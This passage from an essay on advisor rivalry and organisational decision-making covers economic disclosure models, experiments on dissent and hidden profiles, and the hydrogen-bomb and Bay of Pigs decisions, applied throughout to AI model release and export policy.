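Under that assumption, a single biased advisor may have to reveal everything. Suppose the head of product has a safety score between 1 and 10, the chief executive knows he has it, and he wants her to think the model is safe. If he never showed the score, she would assume an average one, 5.5, so he shows any score of 6 or more. She then takes silence to mean a score from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so he also shows a 4 or a 5. By the same reasoning he shows a 3 and then a 2, so he stays silent only if the score is 1, and she can infer that from his silence.

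Paul Milgrom and John Roberts distinguished between sophisticated and unsophisticated decision-makers in 1986, according to *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003). A sophisticated decision-maker understands an advisor's motives and draws conclusions from silence, while an unsophisticated one learns only what someone tells her. Advisors with conflicting interests make it more likely that someone will. For the leader to learn everything, according to Gentzkow and Kamenica, two economists who extended this work, at least one advisor must want her to know the truth, whatever it is. On this account, rivalry is most valuable to leaders who are poor at reading motives, and many leaders facing technical questions are in that position.

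Silence is also harder to interpret when an advisor may have no evidence to disclose. Suppose there is an even chance that a new model has a dangerous flaw. Testing finds the flaw with probability 0.6 if it exists and finds nothing if it does not. The head of product runs the tests, wants to launch, and hides any flaw he finds. He is silent whether or not he finds a flaw, so his silence leaves the chance of a flaw at 50 per cent.

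If a head of safety instead runs equally good tests and reports any flaw found, the calculation changes. Out of 100 such models, 50 have the flaw, and the head of safety reports it in 30. There is no report for the other 20 flawed models or the 50 sound ones, so the chance of danger when no flaw is reported is 20 in 70, about 29 per cent. If the head of safety has less time or staff and finds a flaw with probability only 0.2, there is no report for 40 flawed models and 50 sound ones. The chance of danger then falls only from 50 per cent to 40 in 90, about 44 per cent.

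The same figures show the harm naivety can do. A chief executive who wrongly believed that the head of product was reporting candidly would, after his silence, put the chance of the flaw at 29 per cent and launch a model that is as likely as not to have it, even though she had heard no false statements.

### Why advocates may search harder than a neutral investigator

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in "Advocates" (1999) that it can be cheaper to hire two partisans to find evidence than one impartial investigator. In Beniers and colleagues' account of the argument, a decision-maker can choose a change in one direction, a change in the other, or the status quo. She wants somebody to look for evidence on both sides, but she cannot observe how hard anyone looks, and a contract cannot depend on the quality of the evidence, so she can only tie rewards to the decision itself.

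If an impartial investigator finds strong evidence on both sides, the findings cancel out and the status quo stands, just as if the investigator had found nothing. Suppose a search for either side's evidence succeeds with probability 0.4, and the investigator earns a bonus whenever the evidence leads to a change. Searching one side gives a 40 per cent chance of the bonus. Searching both gives 48 per cent, because the investigator earns nothing if both searches succeed. The second search adds only 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least 12.5 times the cost of one search to make the second worthwhile, which brings the expected payment to at least six times that cost. If each search had at least a 50 per cent chance of success, no bonus of this kind would lead the investigator to do both.

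With two advocates, each earns a bonus only if the decision goes their way. Each has a 24 per cent chance of finding evidence while the opponent finds none, so a bonus of a little over four times the cost of a search is enough to make searching worthwhile. Their combined expected payments are twice the cost of a search, a third of the investigator's. Dividing the work lowers the payments because nobody has a reason to stop after finding evidence for one side.

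Beniers and colleagues showed that timing complicates this. If one advocate finds evidence early, the other may give up, since the decision can no longer go their way. To keep that advocate searching, the leader has to reward the status quo as well, which means she sometimes pays people who have done nothing. She can avoid those payments by having the advocates work in sequence, as when spending ministries first make the case for a larger budget and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. But the decision then takes longer or the search is less thorough. A company that asks its safety staff to begin only after the product team has made its case accepts the same tradeoff, and if the launch date is fixed, it will probably get the less thorough search.

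### How an extra advisor can weaken the search

In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the leader designs the advisors' rewards. In government and most companies, advisors already care about the outcome, and nobody writes contracts to make them search for evidence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, studied this situation with a model in which each expert decides how much to spend on looking for evidence, then reveals what helps their side and hides the rest. Adding an expert, even one with the opposite bias, can leave the decision-maker worse informed.

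The release example shows why. In the first case, the head of safety is the only advisor and has a 0.6 chance of finding a flaw if one exists. The chief executive puts the probability of danger at 29 per cent if the head of safety is silent and at 100 per cent if the head of safety reports a flaw. Her estimate is therefore 71 percentage points higher after a reported flaw than after silence.

The next case adds a head of product who looks for conclusive evidence that the model is sound and finds it with probability 0.6 if it is. He finds nothing when the model is flawed, so his silence is evidence against launching. Out of 100 models, both advisors are silent about 20 flawed ones and 20 sound ones, so when neither reports anything, the chief executive puts the probability of a flaw at 50 per cent. Proof of a flaw would raise her estimate by only 50 points from there, because the head of product's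 silence has already raised it. If testing is expensive, the head of safety will therefore do less of it. The same reasoning applies to the head of product.

Suppose each of the two advisors ends up with a 0.2 chance of finding what they look for. Kartik and colleagues prove the direction of the change, but its size here is invented. Suppose also that the chief executive regards launching a flawed model and holding back a sound one as equally bad. If the head of safety is her only advisor and has a 0.6 chance of finding a flaw when there is one, then out of 100 models she stops 30 flawed ones and launches the other 70, of which 50 are sound, so she is right about 80. With two advisors who each have a 0.2 chance, she learns the truth about 20 models. The other 80 are evenly split between flawed and sound, and she gets half of them right, so she is right about 60 in total, 20 fewer than with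 the one advisor who searched harder.

The result depends on the assumption, which Kartik and colleagues call key, that each expert values each point of change in the leader's belief equally. Release decisions, however, are often all or nothing. If the chief executive cancels a launch only when she thinks danger is more than 60 per cent likely, silence from one advisor or both never stops it. The head of safety can then prevent the launch only by finding the flaw, and having a rival does not weaken the incentive to look for it. In some other models, where findings arrive over time and each side can react to them, rivalry makes experts search harder. The 2017 result is therefore a reason for leaders to ask how much work each advisor did, but not a general case against hearing the other side.

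Whether advisors show evidence they already hold depends on whether showing or hiding it is costly. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) begins with a case in which neither has a cost. In that case, a rival does not change what an advisor reveals, because each advisor wants to create the most favourable impression they can, whatever others say.

Disclosing evidence often requires lawyers to review documents and remove confidential material, and may expose a company's trade secrets. An advisor with mildly favourable evidence may therefore keep quiet, even though silence leaves the leader with a lower opinion of the advisor's case than the evidence warrants. If a second advisor is going to speak, the first expects the new information to move the leader's opinion back towards the truth. Silence then harms the first advisor less, so more evidence stays hidden. Kartik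 and colleagues show that the loss of evidence can outweigh what the second advisor contributes, even when the two have opposing interests.

The effect reverses when advisors risk a penalty for hiding evidence. Such an advisor hides evidence only if doing so leaves the leader with too high an opinion of the advisor's case. A second advisor's evidence tends to correct that opinion, so the first gains less from hiding evidence and discloses more. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. Their result suggests that leaders gain more from rival advisors when an inquiry is likely to find hidden evidence and punish those who hid it.

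Penalties for concealment can still be too harsh. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, point out that an advisor who has to reveal everything has no reason to look for evidence. In the release example, a head of safety who searches has a 30 per cent chance of raising the chief executive's estimate of the danger from 50 to 100 per cent and a 70 per cent chance of lowering it to 29 per cent. The average is still 50 per cent, so an advisor who only wants to raise the estimate expects to gain nothing by searching. Xu and Suen show that some freedom to conceal can lead to more searching and, in the end, to more disclosure. A company that requires its staff to report every result may therefore also have to require them to run the tests.

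### Distortion that nobody intends

All of these advisors choose what to say to serve an aim. But information degrades on its way up an organisation even when everybody is honest and shares the leader's goals, because people at each level have to shorten what they receive.

A caveat can disappear through ordinary summarising. If a report passes through four managers and each keeps the caveat with probability 0.8, it reaches the top with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. "We found no dangerous ability in the twelve tests we finished, and two are still running" can become "testing found no dangerous ability" without anyone writing a sentence they thought was misleading.

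Reporting thresholds cause a different loss of information. Suppose five teams each examine one kind of risk, and the company's rule is to alert the chief executive only if a team thinks a serious problem is at least 10 per cent likely. Each team estimates 9 per cent and, following the rule, reports nothing. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them is real is about 38 per cent, but the chief executive hears only that no team raised an alarm. She would need all five estimates to calculate the combined risk.

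A rival advisor does little about this if the rival reads the same summaries. Two Cabinet members who argue fiercely about a two-page memo both miss whatever its author cut. To correct the loss, one of them or the leader has to go back to the people who did the work. Roosevelt therefore had reason to seek information in several places even if nobody was acting in bad faith.

Concern for reputation can distort advice in a similar way. Krishna and Morgan describe work by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sorensen on experts who have no stake in the decision and only want to look accurate. When such experts speak in turn, they may neglect their own evidence and follow the others, so agreement among five advisors may reflect the opinion of only one or two. Asking each advisor for written views before the meeting reduces this problem. Written views alone would lose the advantage that Krishna and Morgan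 found in having opposed advisors answer each other, so a leader might want to hold a debate afterward.

### Where the assumptions fail in AI policy

Most of the results that favour rivalry require claims that the leader can either check or discount by a known amount. Many claims about AI allow neither. An official can confirm that a model scored 70 per cent on a test of biological knowledge, but not that this score means the model would help somebody make a weapon. Testers can also demonstrate a flaw by reproducing it, but nobody can produce the conclusive proof of soundness that the head of product was looking for, because a model may fail in a way that nobody tried. The chief executive could then infer nothing from his silence. A safety case offers an argument in place of such proof, and the leader has to judge that argument.

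Krishna and Morgan assume that both advisors know the truth, and Kartik and colleagues assume that each has an independent view of it. Advisors on AI often share blind spots, and then a second opinion adds little, as with Landau's overlapping offices. In the release example, if two safety teams use independent methods, each with a 0.6 chance of finding a flaw, and neither reports one, the probability of danger falls to about 14 per cent. If both run the same tests, it is still 29 per cent, so a chief executive who wrongly believed the teams were independent would underestimate it by about half. Officials who disagree about chip exports can likewise share an error about how quickly foreign companies will make their own chips, and their policy debate would not reveal it.

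Opposed advisors might also collude by bargaining across several questions. They have little to trade on a single question, since any shift in the release that pleases the head of product displeases the head of safety. But a department might drop its objection to one export licence in return for support on another, or a head of safety might accept an early launch in exchange for more staff. The leader then receives the unanimous recommendation that George listed among his malfunctions, and she would have no reason from these models to suspect a bargain, because they treat one decision at a time. Such bargains are more likely when the same few people advise on every case.

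Finally, in these models, rival advisors have equal access to the leader. In practice, somebody may leave the head of safety out of the meeting. If that happens half the time, a 0.6 chance of finding a flaw becomes a 0.3 chance that the chief executive hears of it, and silence lowers the estimated danger only to about 41 per cent. With outside reviewers, the developer usually decides which version of an AI model they may test and for how long. A developer can therefore reduce a reviewer's chance of finding a flaw from 0.6 to 0.2 without hiding any results. A minister who knows this will treat the reviewer's silence as weak evidence of safety and put the danger at 44 per cent. A minister who assumes a full review will put it at 29 per cent, and will be more confident because an independent reviewer took part.

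## Experiments on dissent in groups

In the formal models, people understand each other's motives and draw the right conclusions from them. Psychologists and management researchers have tested how ordinary people handle disagreement, usually by giving small groups a problem, controlling who disagrees and why, and comparing the groups' answers. Because they decide which groups get a dissenter, they can tell whether dissent improved the answer, which is hard to do from a case history. But most of these groups decide together, so the dissenter is a fellow member and not an advisor to someone with the final say.

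### Structured conflict compared with consensus

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, had groups of business students work on a company's strategic problem using one of three procedures. In the dialectical inquiry groups, half the members wrote a plan, the other half wrote a counter-plan, and the two halves argued until they agreed. In the devil's advocacy groups, one half wrote a plan, the other half only criticised it, and the first half revised it until both could accept it. The consensus groups discussed the case and looked for a solution everyone could support.

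Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily, and were more eager to work together again. The conflict methods may therefore improve a plan but leave people less willing to carry it out.

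Part of the advantage seems to come from using members' individual abilities. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) reported in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* that groups using either conflict method produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their members averaged alone. Consensus groups did not show the same advantage. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*. The conflict methods again led to better decisions, and with practice the groups worked faster and their members reacted better to the experience.

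It is less clear which conflict method is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a loosely defined planning task and found that devil's advocacy produced the better assumptions, the opposite of the 1986 result, but took longer. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business undergraduates and experienced managers ran a simulated company. Dialectical inquiry left them better placed for the long term than the other two methods and was the most satisfying. Satisfaction may also depend on the setting. In *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (1995), groups that communicated by computer were happier with the process than groups that met face to face.

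In a 1990 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of the early laboratory studies, Charles Schwenk found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who did not. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) point out in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* that techniques such as devil's advocacy introduce an opponent and also give the group steps to follow, so the steps alone might account for some of the improvement. A company that copied the steps without finding a real opponent might still benefit.

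### Assigned and authentic dissent

To test whether a dissenter's sincerity matters, researchers have to keep the arguments the same and change only what listeners believe about the speaker. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, led two experiments that did this and describes both in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

In the earlier experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on one of eight compensation bands, from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Everyone initially favored less than $150,000. The messages each participant saw from the others came from a program, in which two of the supposed group members always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed as well, argued for high compensation out of conviction, or made the same argument after the experimenter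 had asked for a devil's advocate.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who faced an authentic dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their existing position. An assigned critic may therefore make a group more confident in its first choice, much as James Thomson described in his account of the "domesticated" doubters of the Vietnam years.

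The later experiment tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. Nemeth and colleagues had groups discuss a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed objections from a script. In one condition the accomplice was an authentic dissenter. In the other three, the experimenter openly asked the accomplice to play devil's advocate. The group did not know the accomplice's own opinion in the first of these, knew it matched the majority's in the second, and knew it matched the objections in the third. Afterwards the participants proposed solutions.

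Only authentic dissent led people to propose more solutions and more creative ones. The three versions of the devil's advocate did not differ significantly from one another, even though in the last version the group knew that the accomplice believed the position being argued. That version differed from authentic dissent only in that the experimenter had asked the accomplice to play devil's advocate. Nemeth suggests that people treat a role-player differently because a role-player can't be persuaded. On this evidence, a chief executive who asks a worried head of safety to play devil's advocate may weaken an objection that would have carried more force unprompted.

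These experiments counted thoughts and ideas, but more ideas do not always lead to a better choice. *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) measured something closer to a decision, the further information that groups asked for. The researchers formed three-person groups from 201 employees and managers of companies and public bodies. In some groups all three members had privately favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed. Half the groups also used a devil's advocate. Groups tend to ask for material that supports what they already prefer, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than devil's advocacy did. Much of the difference arose because divided groups were less confident and so had more reason to look at contrary evidence.

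Authentic and assigned dissent may work best together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) examined the tendency to put more money into a failing course of action. Three-person groups divided money between two alternatives over several decisions. The tendency weakened in groups whose members really disagreed and who also had a devil's advocate. Perhaps the assigned role made it safer for a doubter to speak, or made the others listen for longer. However, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a study of language models as challengers, notes that playing devil's advocate can threaten a person's acceptance in the group.

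### When the best option is hidden

Many decisions go wrong because each advisor knows a different part of the answer. Psychologists reproduce this situation with a hidden-profile task. The experimenter gives some facts to every member of a group and others to only one member each. The facts everyone has point to a poor option, and the facts held separately point to the best one, so the group can find the best option only if its members pool what they know.

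Groups are bad at pooling information that is split among their members. Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the task in 1985. In their experiment, 83 per cent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18 per cent did when it was split up. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups with split information were about eight times less likely to find the answer than groups with full information.

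There are two main reasons. Members often skip the facts and bargain over the preferences they arrived with. When they do discuss facts, they mostly repeat what everybody already knows, partly because a fact that three people know can be raised by any of them. They also prefer to mention facts that support their own choice.

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to help, but it did not. When they distributed information to split groups into two camps of two, 12 per cent of the groups found the answer, compared with 24 per cent when they distributed it to make the groups agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspected a flaw in the method. Stasser and Titus had tried to create disagreement by giving people different facts, and at most 15 of the 57 groups ended up with the intended pattern of opinions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues instead asked people for their opinions first and then formed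 groups based on the answers.

The participants were 447 students in Germany, who worked in groups, each acting as a committee choosing an airline pilot from four candidates. One candidate had seven strengths and three weaknesses, while each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. But each member saw only three of the best candidate's strengths and all three weaknesses, and saw all four strengths but only two of the six weaknesses for each of the others. The researchers collected the information sheets before the discussion, told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best, and asked for a unanimous choice. They discarded some groups because of faulty videotapes, which left 135.

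| Opinions before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All members had full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All favoured the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, but nobody favoured the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when every member initially favoured a wrong candidate, and videotapes of the discussions indicate how. Divided groups talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for unanimous ones, and brought up 71 per cent of the available facts, compared with 54 per cent. Their members also learned almost twice as many new facts from each other. One unanimous group exchanged no facts at all, because its members stated their preferences, found that they agreed, and stopped. Longer discussions gave groups more chance to talk about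 a candidate nobody had favoured, and groups that talked about him more were more likely to choose him.

The result for mistaken dissenters is weaker than it looks. Choosing at random among four candidates would find the best one 25 per cent of the time, and divided groups in which nobody favoured the best candidate did about as well as that. Unanimous groups did far worse because they began committed to the wrong person. The difference between the two was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044). If one more unanimous group had picked the best candidate, the p-value would have been about 0.11, which researchers would not normally count as evidence of a difference.

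The result for correct dissenters is much firmer. A lone member who favoured the best candidate could not prove the case from their own sheet, which listed as many weaknesses as strengths. Yet 62 per cent of these groups chose correctly, far more than the one-third expected if each member's opinion counted equally. Some of this may reflect who the dissenters were, since the researchers could not assign that opinion at random and had to use people who had reached it themselves. Groups chose correctly about as often when one person disagreed with two others (44 per cent) as when all three disagreed (43 per cent).

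Disagreement brings out information, but the group also has to combine it. In an experiment by Kugler, Fischer and colleagues, with twelve groups of four students in each condition, dissent widened the range of perspectives groups considered, and going back over the discussion step by step helped them combine those perspectives. Groups with both dissent and this review reached the most complex understanding of the problem. In a real meeting, an honest broker could lead the review by stopping from time to time to state what each side has established and how the points fit together.

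### Conflict in working teams

Laboratory groups work together only briefly, so researchers have mostly used surveys to study teams that stay together. They ask members how often they disagree about the work (task conflict) and how much friction, anger and personality clash there is (relationship conflict), then calculate how each correlates with the team's performance. A correlation of 1 or −1 means the two move together perfectly, in the same or opposite directions, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

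By the late 1990s, many management textbooks taught that task conflict helps teams and relationship conflict hurts them. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) tested this claim in *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* by combining thirty studies. Both kinds of conflict correlated with lower satisfaction and worse performance, and the correlations with performance were about equal (−0.23 for task conflict and −0.22 for relationship conflict). In teams whose main work was making decisions, the correlations with performance were −0.20 for task conflict and −0.39 for relationship conflict.

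De Wit, Greer and Jehn's *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (2012) combined 116 studies covering 8,880 groups and found almost no overall correlation between task conflict and performance (−0.01). The correlation was more favourable in top management teams and in studies that measured the quality of decisions. The most recent of these summaries, Yuan, Yin and Sun's *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, combined 268 samples and found correlations of −0.09 for task conflict and −0.28 for relationship conflict. Unlike the 2012 paper, it found no noticeable difference between top management teams and others. Conflict over rank within the team had the most negative correlation, −0.38, although only 15 samples measured it.

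The average correlation of −0.09 is small, but the correlation varies widely between settings. Yuan and colleagues estimate that in most settings the true correlation between task conflict and performance lies between −0.48 and 0.30. If the correlations follow a bell curve, as their figures imply, task conflict goes with better performance in roughly 38 per cent of settings. The negative correlation was strongest where task conflict came with personal hostility. De Dreu and Weingart found a correlation of −0.10 in studies where the two kinds of conflict were only loosely linked, and −0.35 where they were closely linked. Earlier research had found that the two are less closely linked in teams whose members trust each other.

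These surveys cannot establish that conflict causes poor results. De Dreu and Weingart note that failure can also cause conflict, because people under pressure blame each other and start to question the plan. In line with this, Yuan and colleagues found a stronger negative relationship in studies that measured conflict and performance at the same time than in those that measured performance later. The relationship was also stronger when team members rated their own performance, perhaps because unhappy teams rate themselves poorly on everything.

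The surveys and the experiments also measure different things. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues created a difference of opinion among people who had no quarrel, while someone who reports frequent disagreement in a survey may be remembering months of arguments. An experiment by Peter Carnevale and Tahira Probst, cited by De Dreu and Weingart, suggests that the benefit depends on whether people expect cooperation or hostility. People who expected a cooperative negotiation thought more flexibly than a comparison group without conflict, but those who expected a hostile one thought much less flexibly. Two Cabinet members preparing to defeat each other in front of the president are closer to the hostile condition, so a leader who sets up a contest may make both think worse before either speaks.

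### Advisors who want a particular answer

The participants in the hidden-profile experiments all wanted the right answer. Economists have also run experiments based on the formal models, in which they pay advisors for moving the decision-maker towards the advisors' own preferred choice and pay the decision-maker for accuracy.

In Minozzi and Woon's 2019 experiment, a second opinion did not help decision-makers. In their earlier experiment, *Competition, Preference Uncertainty, and Jamming* (2016), two advisors reported at the same time to a decision-maker who did not know exactly what each of them wanted. Each advisor had a reason to exaggerate more to offset the other, and their exaggeration grew as the rounds went on, until their messages carried less and less information. Rivalry had the opposite effect from what a leader hopes for because the decision-maker could not tell how much to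 discount each report.

Battaglini, Lai, Lim and Wang (2019), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, obtained better results when everyone knew what the advisors wanted. They tested Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, in which two biased committee members advise a legislature. The advisors' information improved the legislature's decisions despite their biases, but less information reached the legislature when those biases were more extreme. The two sets of results are compatible with the theory that rivals help most when the leader knows their interests and those interests are moderate. An official advising on chip exports may meet neither condition if a department's budget or a future job in the industry depends on the answer.

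### Tests of intelligence analysts' techniques

Intelligence agencies teach analysts to challenge their own conclusions by following set procedures. One of the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses, lets one person do the work of a rival advisor. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, checks each piece of evidence against each explanation, and favours the one with the least evidence against it.

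Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, tested the analysis of competing hypotheses on working analysts. They trained some analysts in the technique and asked them to use it on a problem with known correct probabilities. Other analysts from the same cohort used whatever approach they liked. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group was slightly more accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) studied how fifty analysts approached a similar task. Those trained in the technique did not follow all its steps, and it may have made their judgments less consistent.

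An older experiment by Paul Lehner and colleagues, *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), found that the technique did reduce people's tendency to favour evidence for their first idea, but only among participants without professional analysis experience. Experienced analysts may have habits that the technique does not change, or they may already follow its steps informally.

A much simpler method worked better in the 2018 study. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61 per cent. Averaging works when people make different mistakes, as with Landau's overlapping offices, and it requires no debate. For a question with a numerical answer, such as the chance that a foreign company will produce a certain chip within two years, a leader may gain more from asking ten people separately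 and averaging their answers than from hearing two of them debate it. However, an average does not show which policy to choose, and it leaves out the reasons behind each estimate.

### From the laboratory to a Cabinet room

Many participants were students, but this is a smaller problem than it first appears. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey studied employees and managers and found the advantage of real disagreement. The 1989 comparison of methods studied middle managers and found the advantage of structured conflict. In the survey research, Yuan and colleagues found no noticeable difference between student teams and others.

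The participants' goals matter more. In the pilot experiment, nobody lost anything by changing their mind, and everyone in a successful group had a chance to win a CD voucher. In *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, Toma and Butera (2009) had the members of some three-person groups compete with each other on a hidden-profile task, while the members of other groups cooperated. Competing members withheld facts that only they knew, were more reluctant to give up their first preferences, and made worse decisions. A second experiment linked this behaviour to mistrust. Competition therefore distorted information in the way that a rival-advisor structure is supposed to correct. A head of product and a head of safety who both want the company to avoid a disaster might behave like the cooperative groups. If the company pays a bonus to whichever of them wins the argument, they are more likely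 to behave like the competitive ones.

Hidden-profile tasks also have a correct answer, and the group holds all the facts needed to find it. A company deciding whether to release a model may lack the facts it needs because nobody has run the test that would reveal the danger. Disagreement could prompt someone to ask for that test, as it prompted the divided groups in 2002 to look at contrary evidence, but further discussion of existing results will not replace the test.

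Dissenters in experiments run almost no risk. Nemeth's accomplices read from a script, and the students who favoured unpopular candidates would not meet their committee again. An official who opposes the president's preference may lose access, as Hubert Humphrey did, and an employee who delays a launch may lose a promotion. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement is useless if people keep it to themselves, as members of organisations often do. The laboratory results therefore estimate the effect dissent can have once someone has expressed it, but not whether anyone will express it.

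Asking advisors for written views before the meeting could reduce that problem, and it also discourages them from copying each other. In the pilot experiment, the researchers used such answers to make sure that some groups contained disagreement. A leader can use them to see quickly whether the advisors agree and, if they do, invite someone with a different view, as George recommended. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that this is harder for a standing body such as a company's board, which makes many decisions with the same members.

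The divided student groups also took about 70 per cent longer than the unanimous ones. That hardly matters in a laboratory with no time limit, but in the hours after an accident at an AI company, the same increase could delay a decision to shut a system down. Executives could limit the harm from this delay by taking a reversible step first, such as suspending the model, and then debating whether to restart it.

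## Historical crises and statistical studies of leaders' advisors

Researchers can't randomly assign advisors to presidents, as experimenters assign dissenters to groups of students, so evidence about real leaders comes mostly from archives. Case histories can trace how a fact that someone knew failed to reach the leader, but historians write knowing how the decision turned out. Statistical studies compare hundreds of decisions, but they have to reduce each one to a few numbers.

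### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials expected. Several American physicists wanted to respond with the "Super", a bomb that would get its energy from fusing hydrogen and might be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody yet had a working design. This is the closest historical case here to a decision about frontier AI because experts disagreed about whether the technology was possible and whether anyone should build it, most of the evidence was secret, and everyone worried about what a rival would do.

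The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that made American nuclear weapons, took technical advice from a committee of nine scientists and engineers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer. Eight of them met at the end of October 1949, and all eight opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, though they put the chance of success within five years at better than even. Six thought the United States should never build the bomb, while Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. The absent member, Glenn Seaborg, had written beforehand that he could not bring himself to oppose the programme. The five commissioners then split three to two against it. Meanwhile, the physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez lobbied officials and members of Congress for the bomb, and Lewis Strauss, one of the two commissioners in the minority,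 wrote directly to President Truman.

Truman asked three officials to recommend whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed it. Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, wanted it, and Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, had not committed himself. The group looked balanced, but it met only twice, and its December meeting turned into a quarrel between Johnson and Lilienthal. Acheson then dealt with each of them separately. He came closest to being an honest broker, although he also ran a department and voted on the recommendation.

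Access to Truman was less balanced. In January the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wrote a paper in favour of the bomb, and Johnson sent it to the president without first showing it to the committee. Truman told an aide that the paper made a lot of sense, so he had probably made up his mind before the three men reported.

On 31 January 1950, Dean Acheson, Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal recommended that the Atomic Energy Commission find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible and that the government review its strategy. Lilienthal signed, but he wanted to explain his doubts to Truman in person. The meeting lasted about seven minutes. Truman cut him short and asked whether the Russians could build such a bomb. When he heard that they could, he said the United States had no choice. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Can Say No?* of a similar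 failure in AI companies, where a record may show that somebody heard a dissent, even if they heard it too late to change anything.

Neither side in the hydrogen bomb debate knew that the proposed design would not work. Calculations later in 1950 exposed the problem, and Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable approach early in 1951, which the United States tested in November 1952. Truman had heard from leading physicists on both sides, but their disagreement did not reveal the error because they all relied on the same early calculations.

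Historians disagree about how much Truman decided and whether he was right. Warner Schilling argued in 1961 that he took the smallest step available and kept most of his options open. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed a weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States could have waited at little risk, because it could have caught up quickly after a Soviet test. McGeorge Bundy regretted that nobody had explored an agreement to ban such tests. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or stupidity. Soviet work had begun before Truman's announcement, which weakens the case for a pledge but does not settle whether waiting would have been dangerous.

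### Kennedy and Cuba

John Kennedy faced two crises over Cuba within eighteen months, with several of the same advisors. In April 1961 he had to decide whether to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. Richard Bissell, the CIA's head of covert operations, had planned the landing, would run it, and supplied most of the evidence that it would succeed. Bissell and the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, kept the plan from the agency's analysts, who thought Castro's position was getting stronger. The Joint Chiefs reviewed the plan but did not regard it as theirs, and nobody had the job of arguing against it.

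Important information about the planned invasion of Cuba did not reach Kennedy. David Gray, the general who led the Joint Chiefs' review, thought the plan had about a 30 per cent chance of success. The written assessment called this a "fair chance", which Gray later said he had expected readers to take as "not too good". When Kennedy asked for a less conspicuous landing, the CIA moved it from the town of Trinidad to the Bay of Pigs. If the landing had failed at Trinidad, the exiles could have escaped into nearby mountains. From the new site, they would have had to cross some eighty miles of difficult country to reach them, but Kennedy seems to have still believed that they could escape.

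Some advisors did object. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., then on the White House staff, wrote memos against the plan but said little in the meetings. Undersecretary of State Chester Bowles wrote a memo opposing it, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass it on. Senator William Fulbright spoke strongly against the landing in front of everyone, but when Kennedy asked the others for their opinions, almost all supported it. Kennedy approved the landing and then cancelled a second air strike meant to protect it. Within three days Castro's forces had killed more than a hundred exiles and captured nearly 1,200.

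Janis blamed the Bay of Pigs failure on groupthink. Roderick Kramer, who re-examined the case in 1998 with newer documents, gave more weight to Kennedy's political calculations, since Kennedy had criticised the previous administration for being weak on Cuba. Piero Gleijeses emphasised a misunderstanding between the CIA's planners, who assumed that Kennedy would send American forces before he let the landing fail, and Kennedy, who assumed that the exiles could escape if it failed. On that account, one blunt question from a rival advisor might have exposed the error.

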